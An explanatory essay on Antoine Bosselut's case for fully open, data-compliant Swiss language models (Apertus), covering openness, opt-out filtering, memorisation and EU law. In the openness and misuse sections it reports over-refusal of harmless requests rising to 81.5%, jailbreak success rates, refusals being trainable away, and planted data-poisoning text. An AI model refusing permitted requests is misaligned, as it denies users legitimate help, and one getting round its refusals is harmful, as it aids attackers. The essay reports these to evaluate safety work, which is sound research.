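# Antoine Bosselut's case for transparent, sovereign and data-compliant open AI models

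## Who Bosselut is, what Apertus is, and what he has argued

Antoine Bosselut is a computer scientist at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and one of the three leads of Apertus, a large language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025. Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to produce new text. Companies in the United States and China make most of the well-known models and generally don't publish their training data. Bosselut argues that public institutions should build models, publish them with their data and training recipe, and leave out text from website owners who refuse AI crawling.

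Bosselut's own statements on the subject are few, and come from two press releases, the abstract of a talk, a magazine interview and a handful of podcasts and radio appearances. Most of the technical detail is in papers he wrote with many other people. Press offices often quote his co-leads, Martin Jaggi (also a professor at EPFL) and Imanol Schlag (a research scientist at ETH Zurich), instead of him, so it is easy to credit Bosselut with things they said.

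### Career

Bosselut received his PhD from the University of Washington in 2020. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and a Young Investigator at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory, according to his biography on *Apertus* (2025), a University of Geneva page announcing a talk he gave there. He is an assistant professor at EPFL, where he heads the laboratory for natural language processing, the field of computer science that deals with human language. His stated research interest is AI reasoning methods that help with problems in health, education and underserved communities. Before Apertus, he worked on Meditron, a family of medical language models.

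He also sits on the steering committee of Apertus's parent project, the Swiss AI Initiative, which EPFL and ETH Zurich launched in December 2023. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a US non-profit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, gave him an AI2050 fellowship. According to the EPFL AI Center's *EPFL Professors named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (2025), the award is worth 500,000 dollars over three years. It pays for work on languages that current models serve badly.

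### The model

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. Software splits the text into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The goal is to lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. Nobody programs in grammar rules or facts, so the choice of text largely determines what the model can learn and which languages it can handle.

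Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight). According to *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team pretrained both sizes on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages and reserved about 40% of the mixture for languages other than English. It used up to 4,096 graphics processors at once on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. A shorter stage, post-training, then taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The report lists about a hundred authors, with Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag as leads.

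Some published figures differ from these. The launch publicity uses the figure "more than 1,000 languages", which is true but imprecise. Swiss Revue, a magazine for Swiss citizens abroad, puts the training text at 15 billion words, which is roughly a thousand times too small.

Swisscom (2025), the telecommunications company that is the project's strategic partner, announced the model's release on 2 September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially, on light conditions such as keeping the licence notice. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it accepts images and audio as well as text, and is better at reasoning, following instructions and using software tools. Jaggi describes it there as a development of the first release, not an entirely new model. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added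 version 1.5 to its assistant Lumo. Users who agree can now send feedback to the researchers, which Anchisi (2026) describes as a first for the team. The official roadmap puts version 2.0 in 2027 (Ibrahim, 2026).

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Bosselut's argument depends on the differences between closed, open-weight and fully open models. The developer of a closed model doesn't publish its weights, training code or data, and customers can use it only through the company's own service. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models are mostly of this kind. Anybody can download, run and adapt the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data and full training recipe stay undisclosed. Ibrahim's examples are Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data. Apertus and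 Ai2's OLMo are fully open.

The vocabulary is not settled. Ibrahim uses "open source" for what the Apertus team calls "fully open", and companies have often used "open" for models that are only open-weight. Hernández-Cano and colleagues object that most models called open are neither open-source nor reproducible, and that developers of open-weight models often disclose little about the data beyond the number of tokens.

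The Apertus team released the finished weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), the training code, the tests it used, and scripts for reconstructing the pretraining data from public collections of web text. An outsider with enough computing power could in principle repeat the whole process. Few have that much, but reading the scripts and inspecting the data takes far less.

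### What he said, and where

The first statements date from July 2025, when the model was still in final testing. EPFL and ETH Zurich had just hosted a summit of open-model developers in Geneva, and the EPFL AI Center's press release *A language model built for the public good* announced that the Swiss model would be released in late summer. Bosselut contributed two sentences to the release. He said, "We have emphasised making the models massively multilingual from the start." "As scientists from public institutions, we aim to advance open models", he also said, and to let organisations build on them for their own uses. His colleagues made the release's arguments for openness. Schlag said that research on the risks of AI needs fully open models, and Jaggi hoped that openness would drive innovation and attract talent.

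At the launch on 2 September he was more emphatic. "Apertus demonstrates that generative AI can be both powerful and open," he said in the joint press release, the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*. He called the launch the start of a lasting commitment to "open, trustworthy, and sovereign AI foundations" that would benefit the public in every country. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or institution can run, inspect and change without depending on a foreign supplier. *With love, from Switzerland*, a post by Public AI, the non-profit service that offers Apertus to users abroad, gives the phrase as "sovereign, open AI foundations", without "trustworthy". Press offices edit quotations, so a single adjective in either version is weak evidence of his views.

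He also gave a radio interview on launch day. The *Antoine Bosselut* page on Avis d'expert‧e‧s, an archive of academics' appearances on Swiss public broadcasters, lists it with three from 2023 on earlier subjects, including Meditron and whether AI can understand humour. A week later, all three leads spent an hour and a half on EPFL's podcast *Inside AI*. They discussed, among other things, what it means for a model to be truly open and compliant, according to a summary on the podcast directory Rephonic.

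Bosselut's fullest statement in his own voice is the abstract of a lunchtime talk at the University of Geneva on 10 December 2025, for which the university also offers the slides and a recording. He begins by observing that nations increasingly see AI as strategically important and want systems that fit their own priorities. He then presents Apertus as a possible "backbone of Sovereign AI efforts" and says it differs from all earlier models in its large-scale multilinguality and its data compliance. By data compliance he means that the team trained only on openly available data and removed the pages of sites that refuse crawlers in robots.txt, the file that lists what automated crawlers may not collect from a website. The team applied those refusals retroactively, to text that others had collected before the owner refused. He complains that open-weight models "forgo reproducible data pipelines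 or regard for content-owner rights".

That last phrase repeats, nearly word for word, the abstract of the joint technical report, which came out three months earlier. So the Geneva text shows that Bosselut holds the view and presents it as his own, but it is not independent of the report.

Nine days after the talk, Swiss Revue published an interview that Stéphane Herzog had conducted on the EPFL campus. Herzog (2025), in *Apertus*, quotes Bosselut on the compliance rule: if the *New York Times* were to block certain crawlers from its articles, "we would exclude it as a source for our data". Bosselut also argued for building something other than a general chatbot, because commercial models are not specialised enough for some purposes and "the more specialised AI is, the stronger it becomes". Herzog gives the example of hospitals that might use Apertus in training systems to analyse radiographs,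 although the 2025 model could process only text.

By then, critics had pointed to some glaring factual errors in the model's answers. Bosselut replied that the team had done "the lion's share of the work" by building and training the model, and that it was now free for others to use. The project likewise describes Apertus as a foundation for other people's products.

Danny Buerkli interviews Bosselut alone in an episode of the podcast High Variance. The episode description lists as topics why taxpayers should fund this work, which constraints most limit teams building language models outside the large laboratories, and which public investments may be needed now. These are the right questions to ask about his third claim, but the description does not include his answers.

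In the 2026 publicity, mostly his colleagues speak for the project. Jaggi called Apertus a model "that anyone can build on without asking permission" in the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. When version 1.5 was released, Schlag said that Apertus is not about competing with private companies' frontier models. Schlag also spoke for the project in Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), an essay that presents the Swiss model as an alternative to corporate AI.

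### The argument from under-served languages

According to the project summary at Schmidt Sciences' *Antoine Bosselut*, the world's 8.2 billion people speak over 7,000 languages, but language models have mainly benefited speakers of the few, such as English and Chinese, that are plentiful in training data. Bosselut's fellowship project is to develop algorithms that help models understand and speak the other languages and reflect their speakers' cultures.

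According to Herzog, Bosselut says related languages can help a model learn a language that has very little text online. A model trained on a lot of Italian should be able to learn Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, from much less text than it would otherwise need, because the two are similar. This is a plausible explanation, but probably only a partial one, since the team also prepared Romansh examples specially for post-training.

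Apertus's pretraining text includes 1,811 languages, about a quarter of the world's 7,000. By the team's own count, that is roughly ten times as many as in other models with unusually broad coverage, such as BLOOM and Qwen3. The figure is best read as a measure of what the model was exposed to, since only 149 languages figure in post-training, where the model learns to be useful in conversation. The team reports benchmarks in a further 94. EPFL's July 2025 announcement first claimed "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, but an editor's note explains that the word is now "capability".

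AI Singapore adapted Apertus, among other models, to several Southeast Asian languages. Its representative Leslie Teo told Ibrahim that the group chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data a model was trained on and how it was trained. With open training data, a team that wants to add a language can check how much text in that language the model was already trained on, which is hard to do when the data is secret.

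### Three claims

Overall, Bosselut argues that developers should publish their models' weights, data and training recipe and respect content owners' refusals to have their work used, and that public institutions should build such models.

Somebody could accept any one of these claims without the others. A developer could publish all its data and still ignore every opt-out (a content owner's machine-readable refusal to have content collected for AI training). Ai2's OLMo is fully open, yet Ai2 is not under public control and relies on Google and NVIDIA for computing resources, as noted on Schneier on Security. A private company could honour opt-outs without publishing its data, although outsiders would be unable to check.

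Bosselut connects transparency and data compliance through sovereignty. By the reasoning of the Geneva abstract, a country that wants AI to fit its own priorities needs a base that it can examine and rebuild, which downloadable weights alone do not provide, and that was not made by disregarding content owners' rights. The abstract does not specify who should build it. Only the July 2025 statement addresses that, and there he speaks as a scientist from a public institution whose aim is for others to build on the result.

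Bosselut's own statements support the three claims unevenly. He states the first directly, at the launch and again in Geneva, though the detailed case against open-weight models is in the joint technical report. He also states the second directly, and the *New York Times* example leaves little doubt about what he means. But the evidence that compliance reduces performance only slightly comes from a separate joint paper on the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between two models trained alike except that only one respects opt-outs. The third claim has the least support. In the statements quoted here, he describes what public scientists aim to do and commits the project to the public good, but he does not argue that companies or private foundations could not do the same job. The launch release's strongest statement on that subject, that AI can be public infrastructure like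 highways, water or electricity, comes from Joshua Tan of Public AI.

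## The case for opening weights, data and training recipe

A model's weights are enough to run it, adapt it and study how it behaves, but not to look up what it was trained on. If a medical chatbot recommends a wrong dose, its weights don't show whether the error was in the training text, was introduced during post-training, or was a guess about a drug the text never mentioned. If the same chatbot does well on a medical exam, it may have seen the questions during training, and the weights don't show that either.

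An outsider who has the data can search it for the wrong dose or the exam questions. If they also have the recipe (the training code, the settings and the order of the data), they can repeat a stage of training with one thing changed and see whether the fault goes away. This is much better evidence of a cause than finding a suspicious document.

Bosselut only outlines this argument in the Geneva abstract, where he criticises open-weight models for lacking reproducible data pipelines. The two technical reports he led with Jaggi and Schlag, on Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, give the detail. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5* that a fully open developer should publish weights, data, code, recipes and "values", meaning the written principles that the developer trains the model to follow.

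### What outsiders can check

The data-preparation scripts show which public text collections the team used and what it filtered out. An outsider can run them to check whether a particular website survived the filters. The order of the data is also public. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model in five stages, beginning with 5 trillion tokens of mostly general web text. They raised the share of mathematics after 9 trillion tokens and added cleaned Wikipedia articles, parallel translations and practice tasks only in the last 1.5 trillion.

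Researchers can use the intermediate checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared and compare that with the data used at the time. For example, Xu and colleagues measured how often version 1.5 refuses harmless requests that look harmful. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of post-training, in which it imitates example conversations, and 81.5% at the end. Most of the increase came in a single later stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the requests in the test deserve a refusal, so 81.5% overstates the problem, but the increase is still large. Anyone can repeat the measurement because the team released a checkpoint from every stage.

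The training code matters most to someone who wants to repair a fault. One group of researchers tried to detect false statements from the activity inside the 8-billion-parameter model. Their method works on Meta's Llama, but it failed at first on this model because internal values grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. The weights were enough for that diagnosis. To prevent the problem, however, the model's developers had to reconsider how their training program constrains certain parameters, and an outsider could not follow that step without the code.

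Anyone can rerun the evaluation suites, the tests behind the published scores. Because the training data is available, they can also check whether it contains the test questions.

Even when a model's weights, data and training recipe are open, the cause of its behavior may remain unknown. The version 1.5 models sometimes claim that another company made them, especially in languages with little training text, which version 1.0 did not do. Xu and colleagues searched the post-training data and found nothing that would give the model another company's identity. This ruled out the simplest explanation, which outsiders could not have done without the data. They suspect text written by other AI models, either on web pages or in the reasoning examples used for post-training, but the cause is still unknown.

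Few outsiders could repeat the original pretraining, which the team estimates used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but they can rerun small parts of it.

### Passages planted to study memorisation

Memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text word for word, is hard to study without access to the training data. A researcher who gets a model to reproduce a page of a novel doesn't know how often that page occurred in the data. If the model fails to reproduce it, the page may not have been in the data.

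Hernández-Cano and colleagues built an experiment into the pretraining. They took long passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books, to stand in for copyrighted books, and divided them into groups of 500. They put each group into the training data a fixed number of times, from 1 to 128, and then published the passages.

Anyone can give the model the opening of a passage from its training data, let it continue, and count how much of the continuation matches the original. The passages are the same kind of text, grouped by how many times they were repeated in training, so a difference in recall between groups measures the effect of repetition. The team added another, smaller set of new passages later in training, between 9 and 12 trillion tokens. Researchers can therefore compare early with late exposure, and use the checkpoints to see whether the model forgets.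 The team found that its training method suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions, and outsiders can test that claim.

The team also planted and published a small amount of artificial text for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker puts text on the web to change the behaviour of models that train on it.

### SEA-LION and MeditronFO

AI Singapore chose Apertus for its openness and adapted it for Southeast Asia as part of a project called SEA-LION. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo calls Apertus "one of the few truly open-source models in the world". He also warns that a truly open developer will probably have to do without some data, and that "this has consequences on performance and general capabilities".

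A developer who intends to publish everything cannot use text that it may read but not redistribute, such as a licensed archive. This restriction comes from openness and would remain even if no website had opted out. AI Singapore also adapted other models, so openness was its reason for including Apertus but probably not a requirement for the whole project.

EPFL's medical models moved from open weights to full openness. Bosselut worked on the first, Meditron, which came out in 2023 as an adaptation of Meta's Llama 2. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights and code of the medical adaptation were public but its data was not, and that only the weights of Llama 2 were public. Nobody outside Meta could check what medical text Llama 2 had been trained on, so Bosselut's earlier project had a limitation that he now criticises.

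EPFL launched the successor, MeditronFO, a procedure for turning any open model into a medical one, in June 2026. It comes from a different EPFL laboratory, and Bosselut is not among the authors. According to Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026), the project's leader, doctoral student Xavier Theimer-Lienhard, argues that people would never trust a doctor whose training nobody could verify, and that AI in healthcare should meet the same standard.

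Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues began with eight public collections of medical questions and answers. Only 15% of this material concerned emergency care. To fill such gaps, they had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write new exam questions, patient cases, and questions based on 46,469 clinical guidelines. When the correct answer was known, the software queried the model up to eight times to get a matching answer. Four physicians reviewed the instructions for generating the text and a sample of the results. The researchers used a method from Apertus to remove material that overlapped with the evaluation tests. They then trained five fully open models on the collection and, for comparison, Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The table gives average percentage scores on five medical tests for some of these models and for MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma.

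| Model | Openness | Before | After MeditronFO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | fully open | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Apertus 8B | fully open | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | fully open | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | open-weight | 60.7 | – |

More than half of the smaller Apertus model's gain comes from one test, PubMedQA, on which its score doubled. The larger model improved on all five tests and became the best fully open medical model. It still scores below Gemma 3 without MeditronFO training, which has less than half as many parameters. Apertus fits Bosselut's remark that AI becomes stronger as it specialises, but specialisation did not make up for its weaker starting point.

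The comparison with MedGemma is more favourable to open data. In a separate test with open-ended patient cases, an AI judge preferred the Gemma model with MeditronFO training to MedGemma 58.6% of the time. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues warn that this judge is worse than clinicians at noticing harmful or unfair answers, so the result does not show that either model is ready for use with patients.

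The documentation also has a gap. About 64% of the medical training material is synthetic, and OpenAI has not published the training data for the model that generated it. An auditor can read every synthetic question but cannot trace a mistake in one any further back. The physicians checked only three question-and-answer pairs for each set of instructions.

### Whether open weights are enough

Most people who use a model will never inspect its training data. They want good answers at a reasonable price, and perhaps to keep their documents on their own machines. Open weights can provide all of that. For them, the sensible choice is the strongest model they can download, which is not Apertus. Xu and colleagues themselves write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, and they used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 to grade Apertus's answers in a factual reliability test.

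Competitors are also moving quickly. In October 2026 Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, announced version 4 of its large language model. The new model has 49 billion parameters active at a time and is much bigger than its predecessor. Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026) highlights its results on cybersecurity tests.

Some of Apertus's customers seem to support this view. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office needs accuracy in several languages and strong data protection. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company, told Swissinfo that his firm uses the model "because it's a good model". A good open-weight translator on a local server could meet most of those needs.

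Schlag concedes the point about strength by replying that Apertus is not competing with frontier models. A better answer is that users can benefit from an audit without carrying it out themselves. A hospital doesn't need to read the training data if independent researchers have done so and published their findings. Researchers also reuse parts of the release, as the MeditronFO team did with Apertus's method for removing test questions. Xu and colleagues point to public administrations and regulated sectors, which may need a model with documented behaviour more than the strongest one.

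So the objection is right about most individual choices of a model, but it doesn't show that fully open models are unnecessary. The Apertus team still has to show that outsiders will carry out enough audits to justify the loss in performance. SEA-LION and MeditronFO are encouraging, but both are mainly examples of building on an open model, and neither is an independent audit of Apertus.

### The danger of misuse

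The other objection is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone may keep a copy. This applies to both open-weight and fully open models. A company that runs a closed model can still block a user or withdraw the model.

Swiss commentators have discussed this most concretely in relation to cybersecurity. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, reports that open models like Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals can exploit the same capabilities. *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a similar view of advanced AI in general, describing it as a powerful tool for finding security flaws that can also speed up malware development. In November the Swiss government received its first reports of attackers successfully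 using AI agents against Swiss companies, according to Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten erreichen die Schweiz* (2026). These reports are evidence of a growing threat but not of harm from open release in particular, since attackers can misuse commercial services too.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Xu and colleagues accept this, so they made versions of each release candidate with the refusals disabled to find out what a determined attacker could do with the model, and gave outside evaluators access to them. The team also reviews each candidate by hand for help with weapons, child sexual abuse and other serious harms, and can stop a release over a single risk that is both likely and severe. People who download the finished model must accept a use policy, although this will not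 deter criminals.

Apertus is not hard to misuse, even with its refusals intact. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version 31.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the model's limited capability. Their figures give this some support. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the larger model scored 56.7%, about the same as Meta's older Llama 3.3, which attackers could already download.

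This is a reasonable defence of releasing Apertus as it is now, but a poor one of open release in general. It also conflicts with the project's ambitions, because Apertus exists, according to the same report, to close the gap with open-weight models, and the model's weakness will offer less protection as that gap narrows.

Publishing the data and recipe as well as the weights has both benefits and risks. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues note that openness lets outsiders test a medical model for dangers, but also lets people reproduce it without doing such testing. Even the fully open Apertus project keeps the criteria of its manual safety review private, because they could help attackers.

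As one of the project's three leads, Bosselut shares responsibility for the review and for the rule that a serious risk can stop a release. This policy and his launch remark that generative AI can be "both powerful and open" concern Apertus, so they do not establish whether he thinks developers should publish the weights of a far more capable model.

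## Respecting website opt-outs and European law

Bosselut told Herzog that the Apertus team would exclude the *New York Times* if it blocked certain crawlers. The newspaper had already blocked them by then. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) list it among the fifty largest sources they had to remove from a popular collection of web text after checking opt-outs in January 2025. Bosselut supervised that research with Jaggi and Schlag.

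A new entry in robots.txt does not affect existing copies of a site's pages. Many developers work from archives such as Common Crawl, whose copies of web pages go back to 2008. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt on the day it visits a site, so an article it copied in 2019 stays in the archive even if the publisher blocks AI crawlers in 2024. The Apertus team therefore filters retroactively.

### How the filter works

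Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked web domains by how much text they contribute to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections drawn from Common Crawl. They took the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones. For every site they could still reach, they checked the January 2025 robots.txt file for rules aimed at AI crawlers. They then went through all the crawls from 2013 to 2024 and deleted whatever those rules blocked. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

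Website owners can keep their content out of Apertus's training data without naming Apertus, by blocking at least one of the common AI crawlers, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form that the project filled in under EU law. The list that Fan and colleagues used in their experiments includes OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, as well as the asterisk that addresses all crawlers. With such a list, a publisher that blocks only OpenAI's crawler is also excluded from the data.

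The project interprets website opt-outs broadly. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier write on Schneier on Security that they know of no other developer that follows opt-outs so rigorously. The OSAI Index, a public comparison of how open AI models are, links to the project's list of blocked English-language domains, so publishers can check whether their sites are on it.

### What still gets through

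If the team could not find a robots.txt file for a site, it treated the site's text as usable. It did not read the files of sites too small to be on the two lists, so this filter did not remove their text even if they had opted out.

The filter also checks only web addresses, so it misses copies hosted elsewhere. Fan and colleagues searched their collection for documents that share a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. These documents made up 0.354% of the collection before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Much of it came from other sites that had republished the articles. Fan and colleagues still consider filtering by address the most practical method, because it is hard to determine consent for each document.

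Version 1.5's pretraining text runs to April 2026, but the team reused the opt-out list from January 2025. A publisher that first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 is therefore not on the list. Unless whoever collected the text honoured the block, that publisher's articles may be in the new model's data, which would break the rule Bosselut described to Herzog.

Personal data gets less protection. The team's software searches for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaces each one with a marker. It does not look for names, home addresses or descriptions of an illness. The team did not run it on code and mathematics, where it produced too many false alarms.

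### What respecting opt-outs costs

Fan and colleagues introduced the term "data compliance gap" and measured the gap in two ways. They first trained three models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One model used the full collection and another the filtered one. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered collection to simulate a future in which every newspaper opts out. The table gives percentage scores on ten standard tests of knowledge and language.

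| Training data | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The filtered model seems to do slightly better than the unfiltered one, but its lead comes entirely from Winogrande. Each question in that test offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the unfiltered model did little better. On the other nine tests, the filtered model is 0.3 points behind on average. (The published average for the third model is 42.6, although its ten scores average 42.75. The discrepancy is too small to matter.)

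Fan and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so their table cannot show how much scores vary between runs on the same data. They conclude that the gap in general knowledge is close to zero, which is reasonable for models of this size. But these models are a weak test, because the filtered and unfiltered versions both scored 32.0% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If neither model has learned much of what the exam covers, comparing their scores can't show much about what the filter took away.

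On a separate set of factual questions, however, the filtered model in the first experiment did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on statements altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured material, and that newspapers help a model to resist false statements. Removing all the news publishers did no harm on political claims or on facts that change over time, which they attribute to republished articles and other sources that contain the same facts. So respecting newspapers' opt-outs may do little harm to a model's performance partly because copies of their articles get past the filter.

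In the second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on filtered data and added some of the withheld text during the last stage of training, with separate runs for news, medical text, and mathematics and science. Only the medical text, from sites such as WebMD and the *JAMA* journals, made a consistent difference. In runs of 1.7 trillion tokens, it raised the score on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on questions about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, the PubMedQA score did not improve.

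The blocked medical sites contain about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. The results therefore partly reflect how much text the researchers put back, and news might matter more in larger amounts. Still, a loss in medicine is awkward for Bosselut because he recommends specialised uses of AI over general chatbots.

Fan and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to larger models, which memorise more and do so faster. Their models were also too small to test scientific reasoning. The larger Apertus model has nearly 50 times as many parameters as theirs and was trained on 150 times as much text as the models in their first experiment. Training a second version of it on unfiltered data would measure the gap directly, but the main run alone took around 6 million GPU hours. Teo's warning that missing data puts open developers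 at a disadvantage is therefore plausible for medicine but unproven for general knowledge.

### Keeping the model from reciting its training text

A model can still recite text that the filter leaves in. To prevent this, the Apertus team changed what the model learns from. The Goldfish objective, which another group of researchers proposed in 2024, leaves some tokens out of the average that pretraining lowers:

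L = −(1/N) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 if the program skips token xᵢ and 1 if it doesn't, and N is the number of tokens it counts. A skipped token still serves as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues skipped about 2% of tokens, or roughly 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion.

The program uses the preceding 50 tokens to determine which tokens to skip, so exact copies of a passage have gaps in the same places. If it chose afresh for each copy, every token in a frequently repeated passage would eventually be counted. With the gaps fixed, a model has to guess at each one to reproduce the passage, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original.

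Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this with the passages they had planted in the training data. They found the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order, with or without gaps, in both the model's continuation and the original, and divided its length by the original's. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the result was 0.178 for passages it had never seen and 0.188 for passages it had seen 128 times. Longer prompts, up to 5,000 tokens, made no difference.

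Low scores could also mean that the model's text was poor. When it always chose the most probable next token, it tended to repeat itself, and repetitive text would not match the originals. The team therefore repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of token. The text became about as varied as the originals, but the scores stayed at 0.18.

The method failed on some famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model reproduced 22 with a score of at least 0.7, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many versions of these works, with different line breaks or spacing. A difference of one token changes which tokens the program skips, so the model can learn from one version what it missed in another. The project's EU summary therefore overstates the result when it says that the method "disables verbatim memorization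 of text sequences longer than 50 tokens". The technical report documents the exceptions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Switzerland is not in the EU, but the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 53 gives these providers four duties:

1. keep technical documentation for regulators;
2. give information to companies that build on the model;
3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
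4. publish a summary of the training content.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, a month before the launch of Apertus. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus model, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two thirds of the threshold. By the same formula, version 1.5 comes to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ for its 17 trillion text tokens, assuming that total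 includes the first version's text and leaving out images and audio. The team plans to train version 2.0 at a larger scale, and it would exceed the threshold with about 50% more computation than version 1.0.

The copyright policy must provide for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That article lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the owner has reserved that right. Neither law expressly requires a developer to delete copies made before an owner opted out. The EU's Code of Practice for these models also addresses the time of collection, asking developers to follow robots.txt when they crawl.

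Retroactive filtering therefore seems to go further than the wording of the law. One can still argue for it on legal grounds, because a developer who downloads an old archive in 2025 makes a new copy after the owner's refusal. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the filter as a way to respect owners' consent and to "mitigate potential legal violations", which suggests it is more a precaution than a settled duty.

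The Swiss National AI Institute has not signed the Code of Practice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that the Code is voluntary and that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The institute published the compulsory summary. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin graded it C for transparency and C+ for usefulness. The section on public datasets got full marks, but the one on crawled data got almost none, because the institute ticked "yes" to using crawlers and gave no details. This gap is surprising for a project that publishes so much else, but it would be easy to fix.

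### From "compliant" to "responsible"

Data compliance, as Bosselut uses the term, is narrower than compliance with the law, but publicity for Apertus has often conflated the two. *Compliant by design*, published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), calls Apertus the only large language model that is fully compatible with the AI Act. It cites no ruling or audit, and the expert it names, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, advises the project. The EPFL AI Center's launch release was more careful, stating that the team had given "due consideration" to Swiss law and to the Act's transparency obligations.

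The wording on the project's website has changed too. In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* page had the heading "Compliant at Scale" and described the model as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November, the Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* page, at a new address, had the heading "Responsible at Scale" and listed the same measures without mentioning the Act. Neither page explains the change. The new wording is easier to defend because it describes what the team does and leaves others to judge whether that complies with the law.

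### Consent and payment

An opt-out rule treats silence as permission. A blogger who has never heard of robots.txt has not agreed to anything, and someone who writes on another company's platform can't edit that platform's file. An opt-in rule would solve this but leave far less text to train on. The loss would do the most harm in small languages, where the team already skips its quality filters because so little text is available. Bosselut's respect for owners would then conflict with his ambition to serve neglected languages.

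Sanders and Schneier credit the Apertus team with a firm stand on opt-outs but observe that it does not seem ready to compensate creators. Commercial developers have begun to buy licences, after years in which many used pirated material. Sanders and Schneier warn that if public developers stay out of that market, they may end up with worse data and fail to share the value of public AI with the people whose work went into it. The institute states in its summary that it has bought no licences.

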